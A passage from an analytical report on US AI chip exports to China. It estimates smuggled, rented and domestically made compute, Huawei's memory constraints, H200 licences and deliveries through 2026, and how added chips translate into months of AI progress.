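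ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 assumes fewer Blackwells among the smuggled chips. It is also sensitive to news, since the Supermicro case alone raised Zakaria's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Both studies build on CNAS (2025), which gathered early evidence such as a single order of 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. Trade records provide a partial check on the estimates. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the ratio of price to computing power in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a substantial part of Epoch's total from one route.

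Rented compute is harder to estimate because cloud companies do not publish how much their Chinese customers use. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated an upper limit from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. King subtracted the chips owned by Chinese buyers or by companies without a cloud business, and the compute used by American frontier developers, which left about 9 million for rent to anyone. The lower limit of 670,000 comes from deals reported by journalists, and King considers it the more likely figure. Even that amount would increase the compute available to Chinese companies by more than 60%. These estimates predate the US rule on remote access of November 2026.

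The delay in sending data between China and data centres abroad is a weak reason to doubt that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, though Zakaria cites it. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another, and a developer can send the dataset once and collect the finished weights. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad, which a ChinaTalk reader suggested as the real barrier, are a more plausible obstacle. The rented compute is also spread over many sites, so only the largest clusters would suit a frontier training run.

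### New supply in 2026

Erich Grunewald, co-author of the CNAS smuggling study, forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. That would be about as much as a single Texas campus that Oracle was building for OpenAI. The forecast divides the total as follows:

| Source | Share | B300-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Legally imported H200s | about 60% | 192,000 |
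| Huawei chips made in China | about 25% | 80,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Huawei chips that proxies had made illegally abroad | about 15% | 48,000 |

Without the H200s, China would acquire 128,000 B300-equivalents; with them, it would acquire 2.5 times as many. Grunewald's figure for the H200s' contribution, 192,000 B300-equivalents, corresponds to about 730,000 H200s by total processing performance (TPP), or 440,000 to 480,000 by FP8 speed. Washington later licensed nearly 900,000 AI chips for China in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), but the licensed chips have not necessarily been delivered.

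The forecast leaves out rented compute because Chinese companies do not own it. Grunewald noted that ByteDance and Oracle's largest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer. At that size, the rented cluster would give ByteDance more compute than H200 sales were expected to give all of China.

Grunewald's forecast of 80,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei now looks too low. Epoch's figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents converts to about 230,000 B300-equivalents by TPP, about three times the forecast, and to more by FP8 speed. It also exceeds the Institute for Progress's range of 62,000 to 160,000, which Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, was still citing in mid-2026.

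### What limits Huawei

An AI chip needs processor dies and fast memory, and Huawei has had trouble getting both. American controls keep the most advanced lithography machines from SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes most of Huawei's dies, so SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors per unit area as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. In 2024 Huawei avoided this limit by buying roughly $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. Epoch AI reports that many of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips contain TSMC dies. The newer Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC, and Huawei reduced each of the chip's two dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect, so a larger share of them work.

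SMIC can probably now make enough dies for the AI chips Huawei is expected to produce. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of it for Ascend dies, it could make tens of millions a year. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, which would need only about 3 million working dies.

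High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tighter limit. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, before American controls took effect, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, devoted only about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects that to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch therefore based its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output on how much memory Huawei could obtain. The last column is calculated from the chips' 8-bit speeds, except for the 910C, for which the equivalent 16-bit rating is used.

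| Chip | Units | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The rows add up to 870,000, close to the published 880,000. Nvidia's output for the year is about 23 million, or 26 times as much. The 950PR, the largest row, is also less useful than its processing power suggests, because it has only a third of the H200's memory bandwidth. It works well for processing prompts but poorly for generating answers.

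Without foreign HBM, Huawei's output would fall to about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Even the figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be optimistic. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM from a source it had not named.

Because of the memory limit, the outlook for the next few years also differs from the forecasts behind the H200 debate. McGuire's median forecast had Huawei's output doubling from 1 million chips in 2026 to 2 million in 2027. Epoch's 2026 figure of 1.5 million is higher, but Epoch expects Huawei to reach only about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese HBM. Huawei could make more by smuggling memory or by building more chips like the 950PR.

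The next table shows what 890,000 H200s, the CNAS estimate of the cap, would add to each baseline. Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese companies make, which implies a total of 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

| Baseline | H100-equivalents without the sales | Increase from 890,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 2026 output, CNAS | 390,000 | 228% |
| Huawei's 2026 output, Epoch AI | 880,000 | 101% |
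| Output of all Chinese designers in 2026, from Epoch AI's figures | 1.1 million | 81% |
| The same, plus smuggling at Epoch AI's 2025 rate | 1.58 million | 56% |
| Chips in China at the end of 2025, ChinaTalk | 1.82 million | 49% |
| The same, plus rented compute | 2.84 million | 31% |

The H200s would add about 110% to Huawei's 2026 output measured by memory bandwidth, and nearly the same measured by processing power. The choice of measure matters less here than the forecast of Huawei's production. The claim that sales at the cap would more than triple China's new compute depends on a forecast that Epoch has since more than doubled.

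### Whether imports displace Huawei's chips

If memory limits Huawei's output and Huawei sells every chip it makes, imports leave that output unchanged and add their full computing power to China's total. This is more likely because other Chinese chip designers, including Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, want the same scarce high-bandwidth memory and could use whatever Huawei did not. Imports would reduce Chinese production only if total demand for Chinese AI chips fell below the number the memory supply allows.

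Prices suggest that demand was much higher than that in 2026. In September, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for the 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. Higher memory prices explain part of these increases, but companies with unsold stock would have struggled to pass those costs on.

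H200 orders also suggest that Chinese demand exceeds supply. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million by January 2026, at least 1.1 million more than the cap would allow. Those unfilled orders would exceed everything Epoch expects Huawei to make that year. Some buyers may have ordered more than they needed because they expected rationing, so unmet demand is probably smaller than these figures imply.

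Supporters of the sales reply that imports would slow Huawei's growth by taking away revenue and developers. They can point to Huawei's growth forecast while Nvidia was largely absent from China. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026 (Financial Times, cited in Tom's Hardware, *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*). Deng (2026) expected Huawei and Cambricon to dominate China's AI server market as Nvidia retreated (*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). Jensen Huang has said that American export policy has "already largely backfired" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*).

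These figures show that Huawei gained revenue and market share, but not that it would have made fewer chips if Nvidia had stayed. Epoch estimates that Huawei's output rose from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, which is more than enough to explain a 60% rise in revenue. Earlier years don't answer the question either. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that China legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, when Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. Huawei then expanded quickly, but it used stockpiled memory and TSMC dies, and nobody can tell how much the H20 restriction of April 2025 contributed.

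The evidence on software is more favourable to supporters of the sales. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but could not complete a run even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch expects such attempts to help Huawei in the long run, because developers who use the chips for demanding work find faults in the CANN software that Huawei can then fix. Chinese developers have more reason to do this work when they cannot buy Nvidia chips. But Epoch thinks this process is at an early stage and notes that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

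Huawei would have to make almost 1.8 million fewer Ascend 950s to cancel the gain from 890,000 H200s, because an H200 has about twice the 8-bit speed of an Ascend 950. Huawei is unlikely to make that many chips in 2026, so lost production could cancel the gain only over several years. If Huawei would otherwise make 1 million H100-equivalents a year, the sales would have to reduce its output by about 30% for three years in a row.

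Weaker software would have a smaller effect. ChinaTalk's estimate of the stock and Epoch's forecast together put Huawei's chips in China at about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If the sales led to weaker software that left those chips 10% slower than they would otherwise be, China would lose 160,000 H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what it would gain from the H200s.

The best assumption for 2026 is that sales at the cap would add to China's compute almost one for one. This assumption becomes less safe as CXMT makes more HBM, because Huawei's output will then depend more on how many chips it can sell. It would also be less safe if exports were unlimited. At the reported prices, an H200 offers 2.7 times as much 8-bit processing power per dollar as Huawei's 950DT, so many buyers would have little reason to choose Huawei unless Beijing made them.

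### Whether legal chips replace smuggled or rented ones

Grey-market buyers have good reasons to switch to legal imports, since smuggled servers can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price and Nvidia does not service them. When the United States lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall, according to Epoch AI. China then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch could not tell whether the grey market recovered.

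But the H200 is a poor substitute for much of what smugglers sell. Epoch estimates that they brought in about 280,000 chips in 2025, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, and that roughly half of the chips were Blackwells. If legal H200s replaced only the older half, they would displace about 140,000 H100-equivalents, equal to 16% of the 890,000 allowed under the cap. If they ended smuggling, they would displace all 480,000, or 54%, and China would gain a net 410,000 or so. The lower percentage is more realistic, since a company willing to break the rules to get B200s can still do so after buying H200s.

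Imported H200s would probably also replace little rented compute. King reports that licences limit each customer to 75,000 H200s. ByteDance's cluster with Oracle, at the size Grunewald expected, would equal at least 575,000 H200s, so a full allocation could replace no more than 13% of it. Rented sites also offer Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies cannot legally import. If an H200 did replace a rented chip, China's total compute would stay the same, but the US government would lose some influence over it. The government can order a cloud company to cut off a customer, but it cannot switch off a chip in a Chinese data centre.

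### Chips that American buyers would otherwise get

Exports could also narrow the American lead by using parts that Nvidia needs for other customers. In its March study, IFP estimated that 100,000 new H200s would delay about 75,000 B200s, which use the same type of memory. In 8-bit speed, the loss is 1.7 times what China gains:

(75,000 × 4,500) ÷ (100,000 × 1,979) = 1.7.

This holds if the supply of that memory is fixed and the stacks would otherwise have gone into B200s. The loss falls on the United States only if the customers waiting for those B200s were American. IFP found strong evidence for all of this in 2026. The three big HBM makers had sold out for the year, and Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory. In early March, Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity from H200s to its new Rubin chips for American buyers while it waited for Beijing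 to approve imports.

IFP presents 1.7 as a maximum, and several things could reduce it. About three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so if the delayed B200s would have been distributed the same way, American sites would lose about 1.3 times what China gains and other countries would lose the rest. The ratio also depends on which part is scarcest. A B200 contains two large processor dies and an H200 contains one, so if dies were the scarcest part, each H200 would displace half a B200 and the loss would be only 1.1 times the gain. If memory makers could expand production to meet the extra orders, nobody would lose any chips. If Nvidia outbid other companies for manufacturing capacity, production of Google's or Amazon's AI chips, or even Apple's phones, could fall instead.

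Few other customers, however, seemed to want the 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly already had in stock. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. IFP therefore found only weak evidence that selling the stock to China would deprive American buyers of chips, although some might want H200s at the Chinese price. Online sellers in the United States were asking $30,000 to $34,000 per chip, compared with the $27,000 reported for China, but some large customers could reportedly pay as little as $17,000.

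Nvidia made another 250,000 H200s between January and early March 2026, when parts were already scarce. With the older stock, that came to about 950,000 chips, enough to fill the cap by most estimates. At IFP's maximum rate, making the 250,000 H200s would have delayed about 190,000 B200s with the combined processing power of 430,000 H100s. That is about 2% of the processing power Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

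## How many chips reached China by December 2026

China received about 1.4 million H20s, nearly all before the US restricted sales in April 2025, and then only about 80,000 H200s. The H200 figure is an estimate based on $2.4 billion of sales that Nvidia reported in November 2026, when it also announced that shipments had stopped. That is 9% of what CNAS estimated the January rule would have allowed. Nvidia had plenty of H200s and Chinese companies wanted them, so the Chinese government was the main obstacle for much of the year.

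### The H20 before and after the restriction

Epoch AI cites estimates that China legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, when the H20 was the main one on sale there. Nvidia sold another $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter ending in April 2025, or 400,000 chips at $11,500 each. If nearly all the 2024 chips were H20s, the total is about 1.4 million, close to ChinaTalk's count of almost 1.5 million.

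H20 sales were growing when the US government stopped them. Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion in sales the following quarter, equal to another 700,000 H20s at the same price.

After Washington reversed its policy in July 2025, Beijing began to discourage purchases. That month China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, according to *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, in which Wang and Delach, two student analysts at Georgetown University, review Chinese commentary. State media warned that foreign chips might allow surveillance or a remote shutdown. Nvidia denied wrongdoing, but in August the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, asked how China could trust the company without convincing proof. The ban on buying Nvidia chips that ITIF cites followed in September.

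H20 sales almost disappeared. On the *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) in November, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. VectorShift's summary of the call puts H20 sales for the quarter at about $50 million. That would be about 4,300 chips, or 1% of the number Nvidia sold in the quarter before the restriction. American licensing cannot have caused the whole collapse, because some Chinese customers already had licences by August.

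### Many licences and few deliveries

Demand for the H200 was much stronger at first, and Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million by January 2026, according to IFP. Beijing authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000, but Wang and Delach report that customers had not yet turned their approvals into purchase orders. The two accounts are compatible if most of the 2 million were requests made before companies knew what either government would permit. Beijing was also considering whether to require buyers to take a quota of Chinese chips with every H200 order.

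The US government caused part of the early delay. The January rule had made licences possible, but in early February the State Department was still pressing for tighter conditions and a national security review. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had delivered nothing to them. The companies also needed permission from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, which decided on each purchase separately.

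On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He also called the quantity "trivial", and Quaggin reported that it included exports to Hong Kong as well as the mainland (*US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). The US government kept issuing licences, and a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms were among the latest to get approval to buy advanced Nvidia and AMD chips.

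The first sizeable deliveries came that summer. ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 H200s in the weeks before 19 August, according to a Financial Times report cited that day in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Each company could buy up to 100,000 under its American licence, although King gives a limit of 75,000. Ten companies buying at those limits would receive between 750,000 and 1 million chips, consistent with the nearly 900,000 AI chips that Washington licensed in six months.

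Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their allowance off the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the same licence applies there. But Tom's Hardware reports that Hong Kong cannot power the chips. Eight H200s in a server draw up to 10.2 kilowatts, so running all 890,000 chips allowed under the cap would take up to about 1.1 gigawatts, before cooling. The shortage of power could greatly reduce what the exports add to Chinese AI, because chips stored in a warehouse provide no usable compute.

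Nvidia had enough H200s to supply China. In August it was reportedly holding around 500,000, built largely for Chinese customers. They were worth $13.5 billion at the reported Chinese price of $27,000 each. But Nvidia assumed no revenue from Chinese sales of data-centre computing products in its forecast for the quarter ending in October. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, contrasted this forecast with the shipments that had just begun.

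### From $2.4 billion to about 80,000 chips

That forecast proved too low. On 17 November Kress told investors that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter.

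Kress gave no number of chips, and the estimate depends on the price:

| Price per H200 | Basis for the price | Chips for $2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $17,000 | Reported price for some large customers | 141,000 |
| $21,600 | Reported Chinese price, if it included a 25% tariff that Nvidia left out of its revenue | 111,000 |
| $27,000 | Reported Chinese price | 89,000 |
| $30,000 | Low end of American online prices | 80,000 |
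| $34,000 | High end of American online prices | 71,000 |

Dividing the revenue from "data centre products" by the reported Chinese price gives 89,000 chips, but that revenue can include servers and other equipment. If these made up a tenth of it, the number of chips would be 80,000.

The revenue may also include H20s, which are also Hopper chips. At $11,500 each, $2.4 billion would buy 209,000 H20s, with the combined processing power of only 31,000 H200s. Any H20 share would therefore raise the estimated number of chips and lower the estimated compute. Both figures would be higher if the estimate included the few chips Nvidia shipped before the quarter began in late July, any it shipped between 25 October and the halt, and all sales by AMD.

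The 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent had received by mid-August would account for about $540 million at the reported price, so most of the $2.4 billion must have come from other deliveries. Some of those chips may have gone to Hong Kong, as Beijing wanted. If so, the number running in mainland data centres could be well below 80,000.

### Forecasts and deliveries

The delivered quantity is far below every figure that shaped the debate:

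| Figure for 2026 | H200s | 80,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire's export scenario | 3 million | 3% |
| Chinese orders reported by January | More than 2 million | Less than 4% |
| CNAS's estimate of the January cap | 890,000 | 9% |
| Grunewald's forecast, converted by TPP | 730,000 | 11% |
| Grunewald's forecast, converted by FP8 speed | 440,000–480,000 | 17–18% |
| Purchases Beijing authorised for three companies | 400,000 | 20% |

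The lowest price gives the highest estimate of deliveries, 141,000 chips. That is only 16% of the cap and about a third of the lowest chip count derived from Grunewald's forecast.

Only Grunewald predicted how many chips would arrive. McGuire calculated what would follow if Nvidia exported 3 million chips, and CNAS estimated what the rule allowed. Because deliveries were low, the largest scenarios describe 2026 poorly, but this does not refute either calculation. McGuire and the Institute for Progress inferred Chinese purchases largely from what Chinese customers had bought before. That method did not account for the Chinese government stopping its own companies from buying.

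Grunewald's total for all sources may nevertheless turn out nearly right, because two large errors cancel. The forecast was 320,000 B300-equivalents, of which H200s made up 192,000. At the TPP rate, 80,000 H200s are worth only 21,000, but Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output is about 150,000 higher than Grunewald's. With Grunewald's 48,000 for smuggled and proxy-made chips, the total becomes:

21,000 + 230,000 + 48,000 = 299,000.

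The H200s' share of China's new supply falls from about 60% to 7%. If Epoch is right about Huawei's production, Huawei supplied most of the compute that Grunewald expected from Nvidia.

The delivered H200s add 9% to Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output for the year, compared with the 101% that exports at the cap would have added. They add about 4% to the compute that was in China at the end of 2025. In the Institute for Progress's FP8 model, assuming elastic supply and no smuggling, they reduce the American advantage in compute added during 2026 from 21-fold to about 18-fold. Licensed sales at this scale matter less than smuggling, which Epoch estimates at 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 alone, six times the compute of the delivered H200s.

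The 400,000 H20s sold in early 2025, in the last quarter before H20 sales were restricted, had about three-quarters of the total processing power of 80,000 H200s but more than four times the total memory bandwidth. They may therefore have added more to China's capacity to serve models to users than the H200 sales did.

The deliveries were also too small to test whether American chips can weaken Huawei. Measured by processing power, 80,000 H200s could replace at most about 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, out of the 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch expected the company to make in 2026.

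### Why Beijing held back

Chinese companies received about 810,000 fewer H200s than the cap allowed. Those chips would have provided nearly as much processing power as Epoch expects Huawei to produce in the whole year. Late American licences explain some of the gap, but the Chinese government also turned down chips that Chinese developers said they needed.

Chinese commentators knew that not buying Nvidia's chips had drawbacks. Wang and Delach found that state media conceded China lacked high-end chips. The financial newspaper Securities Times reported that companies still preferred the H100 and H200 for heavy training work. A People's Daily interview in July 2025 described the Nvidia chip then on offer as inadequate for models with a trillion weights. (Wang and Delach call this chip the H200, but at that date it must have been the H20.) The commentators who opposed buying argued mostly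 about the effects in later years.

One of their reasons was distrust of American supply. Washington had cut off the H20 without warning in April 2025, after Chinese companies had built systems around it. In December the newspaper Economic Daily argued that a temporary loosening could not repair the damage. This is a good reason to avoid depending on future shipments, but a weaker reason to refuse chips that are available now, because an H200 would keep working after another ban. Fear of backdoors explains the refusals better. If officials believed that someone could monitor or disable the chips remotely, they would want them out of government systems and perhaps off the mainland. But that fear does not easily explain why they would let ByteDance and Tencent bring in 10,000 chips each.

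Beijing's desire to protect Chinese chipmakers explains more of what it did. Commentators wanted Huawei and its rivals to have large orders, experience in real data centres and developers who report faults. They also warned that buying H200s would keep programmers on Nvidia's CUDA software and make a later move to Huawei's CANN more expensive. The proposed quota of Chinese chips for each H200 order would help protect Chinese chipmakers, as would keeping most imports off the mainland. Beijing was also providing as much as $70 billion to support the domestic chip industry.

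One problem with this explanation is that Huawei already appeared able to sell every chip it had the memory to make, so it hardly needed protection from competitors in 2026. Beijing may have been planning for when Chinese memory makers can supply more and Huawei has to find buyers for the additional chips. Developers who had learned Huawei's CANN software during the shortage would then be more willing to buy them. If so, Beijing accepted a shortage of compute now in exchange for a stronger domestic industry later. Jensen Huang and David Sacks wanted Washington to make the opposite trade, allowing China more compute now in exchange for a weaker Chinese chip industry later.

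The third possible explanation is bargaining, since approving purchases one at a time let Beijing release or withhold orders as its relations with Washington changed. Reuters describes the H200 arrangement as an agreement negotiated by the two governments, and Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that Trump had turned export controls into a bargaining chip. But withholding orders is weak leverage when it hurts Chinese developers more than Nvidia, which was earning about 98% of its data-centre revenue outside China. Beijing had also discouraged H20 purchases since the summer of 2025, long before the H200 was on offer. Bargaining may explain when Beijing let some chips in, but protection and distrust are more convincing reasons for the low total.

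### The November halt

Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, announced the halt on the call where Nvidia reported the $2.4 billion. "We are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China," she said, as quoted by Ya Libnan, and she left such sales out of the forecast for the next quarter. She did not say why Nvidia had stopped or whether it would resume.

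The forecast alone would be weak evidence, since Nvidia had also assumed no such revenue in August and then took in $2.4 billion. Her statement that shipments had stopped is much stronger evidence. Beijing, Washington or Nvidia itself could have caused the halt. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) reports that the company's China sales came under closer scrutiny after revelations about Huang's private life. On the day of the call, Nvidia also set up a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Both facts suggest that Nvidia was being cautious, but shipments would also have stopped if Beijing had halted its approvals.

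Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, returned as chief executive on 23 November, which removed one possible obstacle. Any new shipment would still need an American licence and Beijing's consent. If Nvidia has not sold its Chinese stock elsewhere, it could fill new orders quickly. Subtracting 80,000 from the 500,000 chips it held in August leaves 420,000, almost half the cap.

### The new rule on foreign data centres

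The day before the halt, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule on the chips that Chinese companies use abroad. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows that the site will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The rule also covers Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case.

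The threshold is 12 million TPP, according to the American law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s or 200 B300s. An operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several small sites, because BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as a unit. If the cluster that ByteDance uses with Oracle in Southeast Asia reached the 250,000 B300-equivalents that Grunewald thought it might, it would be about 1,250 times the threshold.

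A data centre that already served Chinese companies above the threshold also needs a licence to continue, and has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. If it continues without a licence, it faces "future export restrictions", which would affect its next order of chips but not the chips it already has. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose main business depends on these systems, but it also means operators have to find out what their customers are running.

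The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies with an American parent are exempt from this requirement if they meet reporting conditions. An American cloud company would therefore not need a licence just because it operates in Malaysia, but it would need one to serve a large Chinese customer. Another part of the rule makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to use advanced factories elsewhere, as Huawei did when it obtained TSMC dies through Sophgo.

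How much compute China loses will depend on which licences BIS grants and how well operators check their customers. If the rule cut off a tenth of the rented compute in ChinaTalk's central estimate, China would lose more compute than the licensed H200s had added.

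## How a gap in compute becomes a gap in months

Sales at the January cap, about 890,000 H200s, would have given Chinese AI developers roughly two months of progress. The 80,000 or so chips that arrived gave them about a week. Both figures come from comparing the growth in China's compute with the growth rate of the largest training runs. The method is crude, and under other assumptions the estimate for 890,000 chips ranges from one month to almost a year. Most of that range depends on whether the chips are compared with all of China's compute or only with what it acquires in a year.

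### The formula

Suppose that the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor *g* every year, so that after *t* years it is gᵗ times as large. A developer that multiplies its own training compute by *k* then advances as far as the frontier does in the time it takes to grow k-fold. Setting gᵗ equal to k and taking logarithms gives:

t = ln(k) ÷ ln(g) years.

If g is 4.2, doubling a developer's compute is worth 5.8 months. Doubling it again is worth another 5.8 months but takes twice as many additional chips.

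Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The 4.2 used here is near the low end of that range and close to the growth in OpenAI's total compute, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates at about fourfold a year. With a lower g, the same shipment translates into more months, so using 4.2 slightly favours opponents of the sales.

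ChinaTalk put the compute that Chinese companies owned or rented at the end of 2025 at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and an H200 counts as one. For sales at the cap:

k = (2,800,000 + 890,000) ÷ 2,800,000 = 1.32

t = ln(1.32) ÷ ln(4.2) = 0.19 years, or 2.3 months.

The table repeats the calculation for the chips that arrived and for McGuire's scenario of 3 million, with both growth rates.

| H200s added to the stock | k | Gain if g = 4.2 | Gain if g = 5 |
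|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 1.03 | 7 days | 6 days |
| 890,000 | 1.32 | 2.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 3 million | 2.07 | 6.1 months | 5.4 months |

Using Epoch AI's central rate instead of 4.2 shortens each gain by about a tenth. The number of chips has a much larger effect, but the gain in months grows more slowly than the number of chips. McGuire's scenario has 3.4 times as many chips as the cap allows but yields only 2.6 times as many months.

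### Stock or annual additions

IAPS estimated that 890,000 H200s would raise China's processing power by 250%. With that estimate, k is 3.5 and the formula gives 10.5 months instead of 2.3. Both calculations use the same number of chips and the same growth rate, but IAPS compared the chips with about one year's supply.

The stock of chips is the better denominator for estimating a gain in months, because older chips keep working after new ones arrive. With k at 3.5, Chinese companies would get three and a half years' worth of chips in one year, if their other supply stayed constant. That would translate into 10.5 months of progress at the frontier only if developers trained their next models without any of the chips they already had.

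Something close to that can happen at a single site, because companies prefer to build a training cluster from one type of chip and their older chips may be busy serving users. If a Chinese company could build its next large cluster only from that year's chips, the cluster's size would depend on annual additions. Even then, 10.5 months would be too high, because IAPS's baseline is well below later estimates of Chinese production. The next table applies the formula to 890,000 H200s with each of the main baselines and g at 4.2.

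| Compute without the sales | H100-equivalents | Gain from 890,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Everything Chinese companies owned or rented at the end of 2025 | 2.84 million | 2.3 months |
| Chips in China at the end of 2025 | 1.82 million | 3.3 months |
| 2026 output of all Chinese designers, plus smuggling | 1.58 million | 3.7 months |
| Huawei's 2026 output, from Epoch AI | 880,000 | 5.8 months |
| 2026 baseline implied by IAPS | 356,000 | 10.5 months |

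With Epoch AI's figure for Huawei, even the calculation from annual additions gives less than six months. Including smuggled chips and those from other Chinese designers brings that result close to the one for the stock of chips inside China.

### Better algorithms

The calculation so far covers only physical compute, not better algorithms. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference that summarises Epoch AI's research, algorithmic efficiency doubles every six to 12 months, which is a factor of two to four a year. A factor of three is in the middle of this wide range.

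Effective compute then grows by 4.2 × 3 = 12.6 times a year, and 890,000 H200s are worth:

ln(1.32) ÷ ln(12.6) = 0.11 years, or 1.3 months.

The gain is 1.6 months with a factor of two and 1.2 months with a factor of four. For the 80,000 chips delivered, the gain is four days, and for McGuire's 3 million chips it is three and a half months.

Whether 2.3 or 1.3 months is nearer the truth depends on how quickly Chinese developers learn new methods. Let *a* be the yearly gain from algorithms and *L* the number of years by which a developer trails the frontier. A developer with the newest methods and only 1/k of the frontier's compute trails by the time that effective compute takes to grow k-fold:

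(g × a)ᴸ = k.

If the developer's methods are also L years old, its effective compute falls short by a further factor of aᴸ:

(g × a)ᴸ = k × aᴸ, which simplifies to gᴸ = k.

The second result is what the original formula gives, so it applies to developers whose methods are as old as the American models they can match, while the version with algorithms applies to developers who have the latest methods. Chinese companies are probably somewhere between the two, since researchers publish many methods but American companies keep others secret. A reasonable estimate for sales at the cap is therefore between 1.3 and 2.3 months.

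### The measured lag

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Developers release models at intervals, and two models rarely have the same score, so the measured lag depends on how one matches them. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three methods. One can count from the frontier model scoring just above the Chinese one, count from the one just below, or fit smooth lines to both countries' scores.

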